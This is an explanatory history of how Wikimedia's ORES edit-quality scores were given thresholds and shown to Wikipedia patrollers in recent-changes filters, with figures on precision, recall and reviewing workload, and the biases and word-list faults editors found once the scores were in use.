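The developers instead made the wiki software fetch its thresholds from ORES. At first it used four precision targets: 0.15, 0.45, 0.9 and 0.98. These targets were close to the November figures for the four quality levels, so the designers had in effect turned the results they liked on English Wikipedia into rules for every wiki.

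By August 2017, developers had added precision targets of 0.6, 0.75, 0.99 and 0.995, both to suit other wikis and because they had reconsidered earlier choices. ORES computed the statistics for each target when it trained a model and stored them with the model, so adding a target meant rebuilding the models. In a chat log in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement "thresholds", deprecate "pile of tests_stats"*, Roan Kattouw, a developer on the filters, jokes about "bloating" Halfaker's build file. Halfaker proposed that ORES store the main statistics for a whole range of thresholds and let other programs search them. He also considered using the same data to rescale the scores, so that a score of 50% would mean a precision of 50%.

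The result was a small query language. A program names the measure it wants to maximise, then the measure that has to reach a minimum:

`maximum filter_rate @ recall >= 0.9`

`maximum recall @ precision >= 0.15`

A task on Wikimedia Phabricator shows how to write the query in the wiki's settings, where `recall_at_precision(min_precision=0.15)` becomes the second of these lines. Halfaker and Geiger recommend querying for a minimum precision of 0.9 for a bot that reverts edits by itself, and a minimum recall of 0.75 for people who filter edits before reviewing them. A program can query for any other minimum without action from the ORES team.

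The source code in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* shows how the wiki software keeps its thresholds current:

1. It looks up the version number of the model.
2. It checks whether it has already stored thresholds for that version and for the wiki's present settings. If so, it uses them.
3. If not, it collects the queries for all the levels that the wiki has switched on and sends them to ORES in one request.
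4. It stores the answer for a day. If the request fails, it stores an empty answer for a minute and then tries again.

When ORES moves to a new version of a model, the software finds nothing stored under the new version number and requests the data again. It does the same if somebody changes the wiki's settings.

For the "problems" levels, the software uses a minimum damaging score. For "very likely good", it uses a minimum probability of "false", meaning not damaging. A minimum of 0.6 for "false" is the same as a maximum damaging score of 0.4.

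Requesting a new threshold keeps the target measure steady, but the other measures can still change. In November 2016, the "likely have problems" filter caught 46% of damaging edits on English Wikipedia, with a precision of 43%. The following March, Halfaker reported in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Conform ORES sensitivity levels to the new ERI standards* that it caught 33.6%. The target precision was still about 45%, so the flag was right about as often as before but missed considerably more damaging edits.

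### The same targets on English and Polish Wikipedia

The targets did not transfer well to Polish Wikipedia. After testers noticed edits in levels that should not have overlapped, Kattouw looked up the wiki's thresholds in March 2017. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Damaging levels on Polish Wikipedia overlap too much* (2017) gives the Polish numbers, and the English ones come from Kattouw's comparison in the same month.

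| Level | Target | English damaging score | Polish damaging score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely good | At least 98% of its edits are harmless | Up to 0.55 | Up to 0.86 |
| May have problems | Precision of at least 15% | From 0.16 | From 0.07 |
| Likely have problems | Precision of at least 45% | From 0.75 | From 0.37 |
| Very likely have problems | Precision of at least 90% | From 0.92 | From 0.73 |

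A Polish edit with a score of 0.8 counted as both "very likely good" and "very likely" to have problems. One developer asked how a user was supposed to interpret that.

The Polish model was much better than the English one. Halfaker compared them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model stays precise as it catches more of the damage. The Polish model scored 0.92 and the English model 0.39. At the strictest level, with a precision of about 90%, the Polish model still caught 87.5% of damaging edits, while the English model caught about 8%.

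With a model that good, a target of 98% for harmless edits is far too easy to meet. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 edits are damaging. A level could include all 950 harmless edits and 19 of the damaging ones, and 98% of its edits would still be harmless. The software raised the limit to include as many good edits as possible, so the level also took in a large part of the damage. Halfaker pointed out that a level containing every edit on the wiki would already be about 95% right. In the same example, a target of 99.5% allows only four damaging edits.

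The widest level, "may have problems", flagged Polish edits with scores as low as 0.07 when set to a precision of 15%. Patrollers could catch 90% of the damage with a threshold of 0.645, well above the 0.37 at which "likely have problems" began. A "may have problems" level set to catch 90% of the damage would therefore have been stricter than "likely have problems", so the wiki had no use for it.

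The team decided to let each wiki have its own set of levels. Under Wikimedia Phabricator's *Make presence and targets of ORES filters configurable*, a wiki could switch off any of the "problems" levels, choose a different target for it or set a plain number. The defaults from April 2017 were:

- **Very likely good:** at least 99.5% of its edits are harmless
- **May have problems:** a recall of at least 90%
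- **Likely have problems:** a precision of at least 60%
- **Very likely have problems:** a precision of at least 90%

By early May, Polish Wikipedia had three levels for damage. "Very likely good" ended at 0.472, "likely have problems" began at 0.617 and "very likely have problems" began at 0.852. Edits scoring between 0.472 and 0.617 had no level, which seems fair given that their scores were inconclusive. Polish Wikipedia was also to have only one level for bad faith, according to a documentation task on Wikimedia Phabricator.

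English Wikipedia kept all four quality levels but changed some of the defaults. Requiring 60% precision set the minimum damage score for "likely have problems" at 0.879. The developers then found no edits that were both likely damaging and very likely in good faith, a combination they wanted to use to find newcomers who needed help. Matazzoni proposed going back to 45% precision. The minimum on English Wikipedia was later 0.823, which is consistent with that change, and the upper limit for "very likely good" was 0.398.

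The English "may have problems" level does not reach the 90% recall it was designed for. *Formalize fallback rules for automatically determining ORES threshold levels*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, sets the level at 15% precision or 90% recall, whichever gives the narrower range. A Phabricator task proposed building the same rule into the settings. On the test server in August 2017, 90% recall needed a threshold of 0.093 and 15% precision needed 0.148. The rule picks 0.148, at which the model caught 83.8% of the damage. The designers had implicitly decided that at most about 85% of flags should be wrong, even if that meant missing one damaging edit in six.

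The rest of the tuning was informal. If 90% precision gave recall below about 8%, Kattouw would settle for 80% or 75% precision. The goal of the task, which describes his method as "savage eyeball metrics", was a set of rules that someone else could follow. Some judgement was unavoidable, because a model may have no useful threshold for a given target. For the good-faith model on Finnish Wikipedia, the only threshold that found 90% of bad-faith edits was zero, which flags every edit, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *fiwiki RC filters classify all edits as 'very likely bad faith'* (2023).

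Developers of the newer revert-risk model also hoped at first for "one unique threshold for all Wikis", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Set the thresholds Revert Risk models to be used*. Wikimedia later calculated a separate threshold for each wiki.

### Different wording for better models

Once wikis had different levels, the descriptions no longer matched them. The text for "likely have problems" said it found more problem edits than "very likely" but fewer than "may", a level that three wikis didn't have. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Change language describing "Likely" filters to avoid mentioning "May" filters*, the team divided the wikis into two groups by how well their models fitted the test data.

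Twelve wikis, including English, French and Russian Wikipedia, counted as low-fit. On these wikis, the description of the "likely have problems" level said that it finds "an intermediate fraction of problem edits" with medium accuracy. Polish Wikipedia, Hebrew Wikipedia and Wikidata were high-fit, and their description said that the same level finds most problem edits with high accuracy. The level has the same name everywhere, so an editor who works on both English and Polish Wikipedia has to read the descriptions to learn that it means different things. It catches 91% of problem edits on Polish Wikipedia and 34% on English Wikipedia, according to MediaWiki's help page *New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*. According to the same page, the better ORES performs on a wiki, the fewer levels that wiki needs.

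The software chooses the description without checking accuracy. It shows the modest one if a wiki has a "may have problems" level and the confident one if not. This saved the developers from keeping a list of wikis, and it works for Polish Wikipedia and Wikidata, where the level was right 80% and 76% of the time, respectively. On Hebrew Wikipedia, the level caught 89% of the damage but was right only 49% of the time. At least five of the low-fit figures in the same discussion are above 60% precision. Hebrew patrollers therefore read "high accuracy" beside a flag that was wrong more often than flags that other wikis described as medium.

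The team described predictions of intent more cautiously than predictions of damage. Precision for "likely bad faith" was 55% on Hebrew Wikipedia and 60% on Wikidata, and the team deliberately used "medium accuracy" in the confident version of the filter's description. A translator thought this was a mistake because the matching description for damage said "high". If the team had applied the same standard to damage, Hebrew Wikipedia would have had a third description.

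### What a threshold costs in reviewing time

Halfaker's August 2017 post gives an example threshold for English Wikipedia's damage model. At 0.148, the model flags 90.8% of damaging edits (its recall) and leaves 74.3% of all edits unflagged (its filter rate). Patrollers using this threshold would have to review the remaining 25.7% of the 142,000 daily edits, or about 36,500, which would take about 61 hours at 10 edits a minute.

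The post does not give the model's version, and the threshold of 0.148 does not identify it, because the post reports the same threshold for the build on the test server. That build had a recall of 0.838 and a filter rate of 0.81, so patrollers using it would have had about 27,000 edits to review instead of 36,500 and would have missed 16% of the damage instead of 9%.

For a recall of 75%, Halfaker and Geiger give a threshold of 0.299 in their text but 0.32 in the output they print beside it, probably because the two figures come from different versions of the model. The table below uses 0.299, which has a filter rate of 0.88. With 0.32, the filter rate is 0.89, which would save about two and a half hours a day.

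The table also shows the two settings for version 0.1.2, which are the better comparison because they come from a single model. The last column assumes that 3.4% of edits, or about 4,800 a day, are damaging.

| Model | Threshold | Recall | Edits to review per day | Hours | Damaging edits missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In service, August 2017 | 0.148 | 90.8% | 36,500 | 61 | 440 |
| In the 2020 paper's text | 0.299 | 75.1% | 17,000 | 28 | 1,200 |
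| Version 0.1.2 | 0.173 | 90.2% | 35,100 | 58 | 470 |
| Version 0.1.2 | 0.492 | 75.2% | 18,600 | 31 | 1,200 |

Raising recall from 75% to 90% nearly doubles the number of edits patrollers have to open. With version 0.1.2, they would open about 16,500 more edits a day and find about 720 more damaging ones, or one in 23. That rate is only slightly higher than the one in 29 they would find in a random selection of edits, and much lower than the rate of about one in five among edits scoring above 0.492. The reason to open the extra edits anyway is that the 720 damaging ones would otherwise stay in articles until somebody found them another way.

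When Halfaker announced version 0.1.2, he recommended a threshold of 0.492 for catching most vandalism "with almost no false-positives", according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *New models coming to ORES & notes (August 19th, 2016)* (2016). That description is much too generous, because nearly four in five edits flagged at that threshold would be harmless. It is true only in the sense that the model wrongly flags no more than about a tenth of all harmless edits.

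By the same arithmetic, the three "problems" levels of November 2016 would have created very different amounts of work. "May have problems" would have flagged about 35,000 English Wikipedia edits a day, which would have taken 58 hours to review. "Likely have problems" would have flagged about 6,100, or 10 hours of reviewing. "Very likely have problems" would have flagged about 530, which one person could have checked in under an hour.

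### The argument over "needs review"

Before the new filters, editors who switched on ORES saw a small "r" beside edits that needed review. They could choose among three sensitivities, with thresholds of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50. In March 2017, the team planned to replace these with the thresholds of the three "problems" levels. On English Wikipedia, the two higher thresholds would hardly have changed, but the threshold for the most sensitive setting would have dropped from 0.50 to 0.16.

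Matazzoni doubted that "needs review" was an honest description for a level that wide. He wrote that it was built to catch 90% of damage but also caught "something like 75% of good edits". He and Kattouw proposed removing the most sensitive setting, because so many false alarms would undermine the credibility of ORES. They also considered keeping it with a higher precision than the new level had.

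The 75% figure was a mistake that made the level look much worse than it was. In version 0.1.2, a threshold of 0.173 flagged about 22% of harmless edits. Roughly 75% is the share of edits that the level excludes. Matazzoni's concern did not depend on that figure, because about six in seven flags would still have been wrong.

The ORES team rejected the whole approach. They replied that patrollers need to catch nearly all the damage, so a threshold should be chosen for recall first. A flag that is right a quarter of the time, they said, is still very useful to someone who would otherwise open edits at random. They compared the setting to the squelch control on a radio, which lets in more noise when opened but also picks up weaker signals. They also said that ORES should not have any credibility. They called it a "stupid/simple" first pass and said it would be perfect if people thought of it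 as stupid but useful.

They also said that such a setting filters out 90% of the edits that need no review. That is correct for the old threshold of 0.50, which caught about three-quarters of the damage. For a threshold that catches 90% of the damage, the figure is 78%, so each side could cite a figure that supported its case.

Kattouw looked up how many people used each setting. On English Wikipedia, 15,102 users had switched on ORES, and 159 of them, about 1%, had chosen the most sensitive option. The team first took this to mean that few people wanted it. On Wikidata, where the same option was the default, only 10 of 675 users had changed it. Most people evidently kept the default, so these counts are weak evidence of which setting suits patrollers. Halfaker's side accepted a default that did not suit patrollers, because most editors do not patrol, as long as those who do could still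 choose the wide setting.

The same disagreement came up when the team discussed Polish Wikipedia. One participant argued that someone who opens a list labelled "likely bad" and finds that half the edits are fine may conclude that the filter does not work. This participant was less concerned about low recall, because a busy wiki would still have enough flagged edits to fill the page. Another participant asked whether that was true of smaller wikis. A strict filter on a wiki with a few hundred edits a day could easily show nothing.

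In May 2017, Halfaker, posting as Halfak (2017), recommended a recall target of 75% for "likely have problems" in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*. Matazzoni expected this to give a precision of about 20%, lower than most people would expect from the word "likely". Halfaker had checked 30 recent edits selected with his recommended thresholds and judged 19 of them to be damaging in some way. He was the only judge, and with so few edits the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 80%. But even 44% is about twice the precision estimated from the test data, so the live flags may have been more useful than the published statistics implied.

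Halfaker added that he had objected to precision targets several times during the filters' design, and called the naming scheme "unfortunate". A level that is nearly always right but finds only a tenth of the damage is little help to a patroller who wants to catch most of it. However, his alternative would have put the word "likely" on edits that were probably fine, according to the test data.

The team kept all three sensitivities. Another file in Wikimedia's *Code Coverage* shows the old settings matched to the new levels, with the most sensitive setting matched to "may have problems". The default on most wikis was "likely have problems", so an English Wikipedia editor who never opened the preferences would see an "r" on about a third of the damaging edits.

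## 2017: How the filters show flagged edits to patrollers

Patrollers see the effect of a threshold only after software compares it with an edit's score and changes the page. On Wikipedia, the ORES extension does this. It is an add-on for MediaWiki, the software that runs the site. According to Wikimedia's *Write prototype MediaWiki extension to surface ORES scores*, the extension was originally meant to fetch and store scores as new edits came in and, optionally, to display them in recent changes.

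### From ORES to the recent-changes page

A score reaches a patroller's screen in four steps:

1. After someone saves an edit, the extension requests the score in a background job, as Wikimedia's developers noted when they copied the arrangement for a later tool.
2. It stores the score in the wiki's own database, along with the revision number and the model.
3. When a patroller opens the recent-changes page, the software looks up the stored score of each edit in the list.
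4. It checks which levels include that score and labels the line accordingly, and the browser uses the labels to colour it.

Wikimedia's *Clean up ScoreLookup implementations* describes separate components for getting scores from ORES and for looking them up in the database. The page uses the second, so it does not have to wait for ORES, and the stored scores survive if the service goes down. (The filters also need thresholds, though, and the wiki keeps those for only a day.)

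Some of this work happens twice, because ORES also starts scoring nearly every new edit on its own. In Wikimedia's *Merge ORES precaching with ORESFetchScoreJob*, a developer said the two routes did "pretty much the same" and asked whether to merge them, but the team declined.

With no prediction filter on, Wikimedia's software lists every edit, scored or not. When a patroller chooses a quality or intent filter, the software adds a condition on the score to the database query, which excludes every edit without a stored score. A new edit is therefore missing from the filtered list until its background job finishes, however bad the edit is. ORES usually scores an edit in about a second, so the delay should be short unless jobs pile up.

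The code ignores any score attached to two kinds of entry. Logged actions, such as blocks and page deletions, are not edits to a page's text. "External" entries report changes on another wiki, such as a Wikidata edit that affects a Wikipedia article. A quality filter conflicts with the filter for logged actions. In a task on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker, the team planned a message to tell patrollers who combine the two that predictions "are not available for logged actions". A note in the tooltip plans on Phabricator suggests the team also hoped to score Wikidata changes, but the 2025 version of the code still excluded external entries.

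### The red "r" of 2016

The ORES review tool, the first screen to use the stored scores, was much simpler than the filters. Halfak (2016) announced it in *ORES going into production (June 22, 2016)* as a beta feature, which users can switch on before its general release. It started on Wikidata and Persian Wikipedia, and five more Wikipedias were to follow, including the English one. Halfak encouraged editors to use the tool "but also to be skeptical of the predictions made".

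The tool shaded the lines of probably damaging edits and marked them with a red "r" for "needs review". An option called "Hide probably good edits" hid the rest. According to MediaWiki's *ORES review tool*, the default threshold was deliberately low to catch almost all vandalism. By March 2017, however, the default on most wikis was 0.70. On English Wikipedia, a threshold of 0.75 had caught 46% of damaging edits, so 0.70 can't have caught much more than half. Vandalism may be easier to catch than other damage, but "almost all" was probably true only of wikis with better models or lower thresholds.

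Users could change the sensitivity, but the setting could be confusing. One user who thought they knew how ORES worked saw the words "ORES threshold for damaging model" and "was clueless for a few seconds", according to their comment on Wikimedia Phabricator. The options were "hard" and "soft". A proposed rewording had "High (flags fewer edits)", while the documentation for the finished tool has "High (flags more edits)". Both make sense because a high threshold gives low sensitivity, but users could easily choose the wrong option.

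"Hide probably good edits" was ambiguous too. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a team member asked whether it should hide everything below the chosen threshold or only edits that were very likely good. The 2024 version of Wikimedia's code hides everything that does not score above the threshold. The English Wikipedia threshold for "likely have problems" was then 0.823. At that setting, an edit scoring 0.8 would count as "probably good", although about a quarter of the edits with similar scores in Halfaker's 2016 data were damaging.

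The old tool's flags had the advantage of working as a shared to-do list, because the shading and the "r" went away once a patroller checked an edit and marked it as "patrolled". The colours in the newer filters depend only on the score, so an edit keeps its colour after someone has checked it, and a second patroller may open it unnecessarily.

### The filters of 2017

The new interface has a search bar above the list of edits. Clicking it opens a panel of grouped filters, and each active filter appears as a tag above the bar. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quick tour* explains that the new filters select the kinds of edits to include, whereas the old ones excluded edits. Adding a second filter from the same group widens the selection, and adding one from another group narrows it. For example, "Newcomers", "Learners" and "Likely have problems" together show edits by newcomers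 or learners that are likely to have problems.

If a patroller selects nothing in a group, that group has no effect. For most groups, selecting everything also has no effect. In the prediction groups, however, selecting every level still excludes logged actions and other entries without scores, because they do not belong to any level.

The "Contribution quality" filters use the damaging score, and the "User intent" filters use the good-faith score. The team's planned help text for the panel says that "Stricter, more accurate filters find fewer false positives but miss more of their targets." "Accurate" here refers to precision. *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters* explains that less accurate filters are also offered because "such accuracy can come at a cost".

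According to the same page, the widest level is useful despite its low precision on English Wikipedia, because a patroller who opens edits from it finds damage at least three times as often as one who opens edits at random. Experienced patrollers also do better than random, according to the page, because they use other clues as well.

A button marked "Highlight results" adds a colour menu beside every filter. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/Highlighting function* lists five colours: blue, green, yellow, orange and red. A patroller can highlight one kind of edit while keeping all the others on the page. If an edit matches two highlights, its background becomes a blend of both colours, and a dot for each colour appears in the left margin. The page recommends using no more than two colours at a time.

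Some editors group the day's changes to each page under a single summary line. If the edits in a group have different colours, the summary line turns grey and only the dots show which colours the group contains. A patroller scanning for red bands could easily miss a bad edit in such a group.

No quality or intent filter is on by default, so a new user's list includes edits whatever their score. Users can turn on a filter through a preference to show only likely problem edits. Another preference adds default colours. In the 2025 code, "may have problems" gets the third colour in the palette, "likely" the fourth and "very likely" the fifth. If the palette follows the order on the help page, these are yellow, orange and red. The code skips levels wider than the user's chosen threshold, so with the usual setting of "likely", "may have problems" gets no colour. Editors without this preference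 see no colours until they choose some.

The Signpost reported in July 2017 that users of the beta could bookmark their filters instead of choosing them again on every visit. They could also load new results without reloading the page, or turn on live updates to see edits as they arrived.

The same filters were later added to the watchlist, where they worked less well. English Wikipedia's watchlist already had dots in the left margin, blue for changes the user had seen and bright green for the rest. The new dots had tested well with users, but they went in the same place. Tests reported on Phabricator, Wikimedia's task tracker, also showed delays. In one, adding the "May have problems" filter made the watchlist about five seconds slower, while recent changes still took about three seconds in total. In another, a page with several highlights took 2.5 seconds to start up, mostly because of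 the highlighting.

### What a flagged line tells the patroller

Each line also shows the page title, the time, the size of the change, any comment from the editor, a link to the diff and the editor's name. In 2017, unregistered editors were identified by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) instead of a name. A registered editor's name is a red link if they have no user page, because MediaWiki shows links to missing pages in red. Many newcomers have not made a user page, so a red name is a rough sign of a new account.

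The line shows neither the raw score nor any reason for it. On English Wikipedia in March 2017, edits scoring 0.76 and 0.91 both belonged to "likely have problems" and would have had the same colour. A patroller also can't tell whether the score came from swear words, from capitals or largely from the editor's lack of an account. The last case is the most awkward, because the patroller sees the IP address beside the colour and may take it as a second reason for suspicion, although the score already reflects it.

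The page contains the score but doesn't display it. The developer Ladsgroup (2016) announced in *ORES scores is injected to js configs (October 29th, 2016)* that the extension now put the scores into data that scripts on the page could read. Ladsgroup used this to cut a "huge" script for displaying scores down to several lines, and also gave the recent-changes page a rainbow of colours for fun. Users who can write or install such scripts can see the score, while everyone else sees only the level.

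### Hunting obvious vandalism

Suppose a patroller on English Wikipedia has half an hour and wants only clear cases. With the filters, they can:

1. Open recent changes and select "Very likely have problems".
2. Click "Highlight results" and colour "Likely bad faith" red, without selecting it as a filter.
3. Open the diffs of the red lines first, then the others.
4. Revert the edits that turn out to be damaging and leave the rest.
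5. Save the combination for next time.

The second step uses a colour instead of a filter because "likely bad faith" is wrong about half the time, and filtering by it could also hide some real vandalism.

This patroller would waste little time, since about nine in ten of the edits would be damaging. But they would soon run out of edits to review, because only about 530 are flagged a day, or roughly one every three minutes.

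Patrollers who want to catch more can use a method on the help page that combines a broad filter with colours. They filter for "May have problems", then highlight "Likely have problems" in yellow and "Very likely have problems" in red. Under the instructions, they then look for yellow, red and orange bands. In practice there should be no red bands, because every edit in the strictest level is also in the middle level, so it gets both colours and appears orange.

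Halfaker's figures from November 2016 are enough to estimate what 500 lines of this list would contain.

| Colour | Lines | Damaging edits among them |
|---|---|---|
| Orange | 8 | 7 |
| Yellow | 80 | 31 |
| None | 412 | 37 |

Nearly all the orange lines are damaging, and a patroller could check them in a minute. About two in five yellow lines are damaging. But half of the damaging edits are in uncoloured lines, where a patroller has to open about 11 edits to find a bad one. The colours are useful for deciding where to start, but there is a risk that patrollers will stop after checking the coloured lines.

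### Filtering, highlighting and sorting

Filtering removes edits from the page, so the patroller cannot catch any damage in them. Out of 500 consecutive edits to English Wikipedia, about 20 would be damaging. The "May have problems" filter would keep 123 of the 500, including 18 of the damaging ones. "Very likely have problems" would keep about two edits. If the patroller instead highlights the two stricter levels without filtering, all 500 edits stay on the page and about 22 are coloured, including nine damaging ones. The other 11 damaging edits are not coloured, but an experienced patroller might still spot one from an odd comment or a large deletion.

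Filtering also makes the list go further back in time, because the filter is part of the database query and the page fills up with older matches. At 142,000 edits a day, 500 lines cover about five minutes unfiltered, about 20 minutes with "May have problems", two hours with "Likely have problems", and most of a day with "Very likely have problems". Bots and other patrollers would already have reverted much of the vandalism in that last list.

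A filter that shows only the latest revision of each page helps with this. When someone reverts a bad edit, the revert becomes the latest revision and the bad edit drops out of the list. But the filter also hides unrepaired vandalism if someone later changes something else on the page, such as a comma.

Sorting edits by score requires no threshold. The built-in filters did not offer sorting, but Ladsgroup suggested that users could write scripts to sort the rows, and Huggle already showed the edits most likely to be vandalism first. Sorting can also separate edits that share a colour. In Halfaker's 2016 data, edits scoring around 0.9 were about twice as likely to be damaging as those scoring around 0.8. Under the help page's recipe, most edits in both groups would be yellow, but a sorted list would put the higher-scoring ones first.

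Sorting edits by score makes the scores look more precise than they are, since retraining a model on the same data can move a score by a tenth. It also removes the edits from chronological order, so a patroller may not notice that three edits in a row came from the same person. A script that uses the page's own data can sort only the edits already on the page, which cover only the last few minutes if no filter is applied.

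A broad filter with colours is probably the best of these for catching damage before readers see it, provided the patroller goes on to check the remaining edits after the coloured ones. A patroller with only a few minutes would do better with a sorted list.

### Finding newcomers who meant well

The other task is to find people who made a mistake while trying to help, so that someone can explain it to them. According to the help page for the quality and intent filters, only about half of problem edits on English Wikipedia are intentional vandalism. In the sample Halfaker described, closer to two-thirds were in bad faith. If 4,800 edits a day are damaging, roughly 1,700 to 2,400 of them are well-meant.

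The help page has a recipe for thanking newcomers for good edits, but none for this. A patroller can adapt it:

1. Clear the default filters with the bin icon, then select "Page edits" and "Human (not bot)".
2. Select "Likely have problems" under quality and "Very likely good faith" under intent.
3. Select "Newcomers" and "Learners" under experience.
4. Highlight "Newcomers" in green to tell the two groups apart.
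5. Open each diff. If the edit is damaging, repair it or revert it, and write to the editor about what went wrong.

Newcomers are editors with fewer than 10 edits and four days of activity. Learners have more experience than that, but fewer than 500 edits and 30 days of activity.

The second step may produce an empty list, as it did when developers tried this combination on English Wikipedia in 2017. If the first model scores an edit as damaging enough to pass its filter, the second usually scores it as bad faith. The patroller can switch to "May have problems", but most edits at that level are harmless, and requiring good faith also removes many of the most obviously damaging ones. Most of the newcomers in the new list will have done nothing wrong, so it is even more important than usual to open the diff before writing to anyone.

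The experience filters in the third step find only registered users, so they exclude first-time editors without an account. Selecting "Unregistered" as well causes a conflict, which the team planned to explain in a tooltip. Leaving the experience filters off and using them only as highlights works better, with green for newcomers and blue for unregistered editors. The list will be longer, but it will include unregistered editors, whose edits the model already rates as more likely to be damaging because they have no account.

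Handling well-meant mistakes takes more work than hunting vandalism, because the patroller needs three groups of filters instead of one and has to write a message instead of just reverting. The old "r" did not distinguish between the two kinds of edit, but the new filters let patrollers look specifically for well-meant mistakes.

### From beta to default, March to October 2017

Developers added the ORES predictions to the new filters in March 2017. The Collaboration Team had first intended the interface only for wikis with ORES, but then decided to offer it to all wikis. Wikis without ORES would get the filters and colours but no predictions of quality or intent.

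At the same time, the team turned ORES on for everyone on the wikis where it had been optional. People who already used the review tool moved to the new filters automatically. Everyone else would get the red letter, a feature described as "not intrusive" in the plan on Wikimedia's tracker.

Editors on Polish Wikipedia were surprised to find a red letter (a "p" in Polish) in their lists, and it stayed there whether they turned the highlighting preference on or off, according to Wikimedia's *Review ORES prediction visibility on wikis where they are enabled by default*. On 30 March the team made the letter black unless highlighting was on. The person who passed on the feedback noted that nobody had objected to the predictions themselves.

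People kept complaining that the letter was too prominent. In April, before the release on English Wikipedia, the team added a preference to hide the letter on recent changes. Wikimedia's *Tweak ORES-Related Preferences for Watchlist and RC Page ahead of next release* also replaced "may be damaging" in the legend with "may have problems". The new wording is kinder to the editor, but the model and its scores did not change.

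The team had considered dropping the letter from recent changes. In Wikimedia's *Enable parts of ORES extension by default*, one developer called it redundant and pointed out that it did not match any of the new colours. A colleague replied that it could be a "first safeguard", because without it users would see a uniform list and have to take extra steps to find damage. In the later code, the letter appears only for people who have turned off the new interface.

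The interface left beta in September. It became the default on Catalan, French and Hebrew Wikipedia on 19 September, according to Wikimedia's *Graduate New Filters UX out of beta on Recent Changes*. Most other wikis were due the following week. Wikimedia's deployment plan let a community ask for a delay if its objections were "sensible, consistent with the project, actionable, realistic", as judged by the development team. The last group was due in the week of 1 October, so even a successful objection would not have delayed the change for long.

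After the releases on recent changes and the watchlist, Wikimedia's staff summarised what editors disliked. Editors found the controls too prominent compared with the list of edits, especially on the watchlist, where people did not filter very often. With many filters on, it was hard to see at a glance which ones were active. Experienced users also cared about how many clicks each action took. The staff wrote that they could not do everything and looked for a short list of valuable fixes. The interface now has a compact mode that hides most of the controls, which addresses the first complaint.

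These complaints were about the controls, which matter to patrollers who use a page hundreds of times a day. They give little evidence of whether the flags helped anyone choose better edits to check. The team closed the project confident that it had built "a very robust product", and it put off several planned features.

Editors can still return to the old page by choosing "Use non-JavaScript interface" in their preferences. They then get the letter, which the code sets from the damaging score without using the good-faith score. MediaWiki's *Help:New filters for edit review/FAQ* wrongly describes the letter as marking "all bad-faith intent changes". An editor who believed the FAQ would assume that every flagged newcomer was a vandal.

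## 2015 to 2018: Faults that editors found once the scores were in use

Editors found several faults that the test statistics had not shown, but only after they began patrolling with the scores or, on Spanish Wikipedia, after a bot began using them to revert edits. They could seldom fix these faults themselves, because the ORES team and the Wikimedia Foundation's developers controlled the models, the word lists and most of the thresholds.

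### Every newcomer's edit looked damaging

Soon after ORES went into service, people complained that its damage models were biased against unregistered editors. The models were still linear support vector machines, which the team was already considering replacing with boosted trees. Halfaker and Geiger report that the team compared the two methods using feature injection, which replaces a feature of an edit with a chosen value.

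They scored the same set of test edits three times with each kind of model:

1. with the real features of each edit
2. as if an unregistered editor had made every edit
3. as if a newly registered editor had made every edit

All the other features stayed the same, so any change in a score had to come from the information about the editor.

In the first run, with the real features, both models gave most harmless edits low scores and most damaging edits high ones, but the linear model gave a large group of harmless edits scores of around 0.8. In the second and third runs, the linear model flagged nearly every edit as damaging, while the boosted trees still separated damaging edits from harmless ones. The group at around 0.8 in the first run was probably the same fault on a smaller scale, made up of good edits by people who really were unregistered or new.

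The linear model added a fixed amount to an edit's total if the editor had no account. Suppose that amount is 3, and the other features give totals between −3 and 1. On the logistic scale, the lowest score rises from 0.05 to 0.5 and the highest from 0.73 to 0.98. The unregistered editors' edits stay in the same order, so a patroller who looked only at those could still start with the worst. But a tool that flagged every edit scoring 0.5 or higher would flag all of them and only some of the edits by registered editors. Boosted trees can give the missing account less weight when nothing else about the edit looks bad.

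The team switched to boosted trees, which stopped the models from flagging nearly everything by a newcomer but did not remove the bias. In a discussion on Wikimedia's issue tracker, one participant called the switch "a huge improvement" but said the problem remained, and asked how a model would perform if trained without the registration feature. Halfaker replied that the models would lose some accuracy, and that the communities should have a say before anyone removed registration or account age as features.

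With both features left out, the English damage model's chance of scoring a random damaging edit above a random harmless one fell from 0.90 to 0.82, so it would have put such pairs in the wrong order nearly twice as often. Patrollers would have had to open more harmless edits to find the same amount of damage, in exchange for fairer treatment of people without accounts. Halfaker did not want to settle this alone, which seems right, but keeping the features was also a decision, and newcomers had little part in it.

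After the switch, an editor on Romanian Wikipedia complained that the model still marked mostly anonymous users' edits as likely damaging. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Disproportionate number of anonymous users in likely damaging results on rowiki*, the model marked 502 of about 3,300 recent changes that nobody had patrolled yet, and logged-in users had made only six of those. Among the last 5,000 changes of any kind, it marked 463, ten of them by logged-in users.

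These counts suggest bias but do not measure it, because unregistered editors may have made most of the damaging edits, and the editor did not report how many flagged edits in each group were harmless. TeBlunthuis and colleagues later found that the ORES model they studied greatly overestimated the chance that unregistered editors' edits were damaging.

Halfaker and Geiger doubt they would have noticed the original fault without the complaints. The usual statistics pool all editors, so a model can do well on them while treating one group badly. The service was open to all, so anyone could have run the injection test, but only the ORES team could deploy a different kind of model.

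### The Italian word for "has"

Italian Wikipedia was one of the first wikis to get the edit-quality models. Rotpunkt, a volunteer who had helped the team design the features for Italian, set up a page where editors could report false alarms. Within several hours, Rotpunkt and a few others noticed patterns in the reports and began to sort them under headings.

One heading was "correzioni verbo avere" (corrections to the verb "to have"). The Italian for "has" is "ha", which the damage model treated as laughter. The team had included "ha" in a feature that counts informal words because, in English and many other languages, it seldom appears in an encyclopedia except as a joke. The feature's list included English words even on other wikis because most of those wikis get some vandalism in English.

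The fault was especially unfair to people who corrected grammar. Writing "a" for "ha" is a common spelling mistake in Italian. Someone who adds the missing letter changes almost nothing except to add one "informal word", so the model has little else to base its score on. The fault probably also made the feature less useful for detecting real vandalism, because the counts included an ordinary verb as well as joking.

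The team removed only "ha" from the Italian list, because "hahaha" is still a good sign of vandalism in Italian. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Status update June 3rd 2017* (2017) announced a more general fix that let developers write exceptions to the patterns that find bad and informal words. They could then keep a pattern for laughter but exclude "ha" in Italian and Hungarian.

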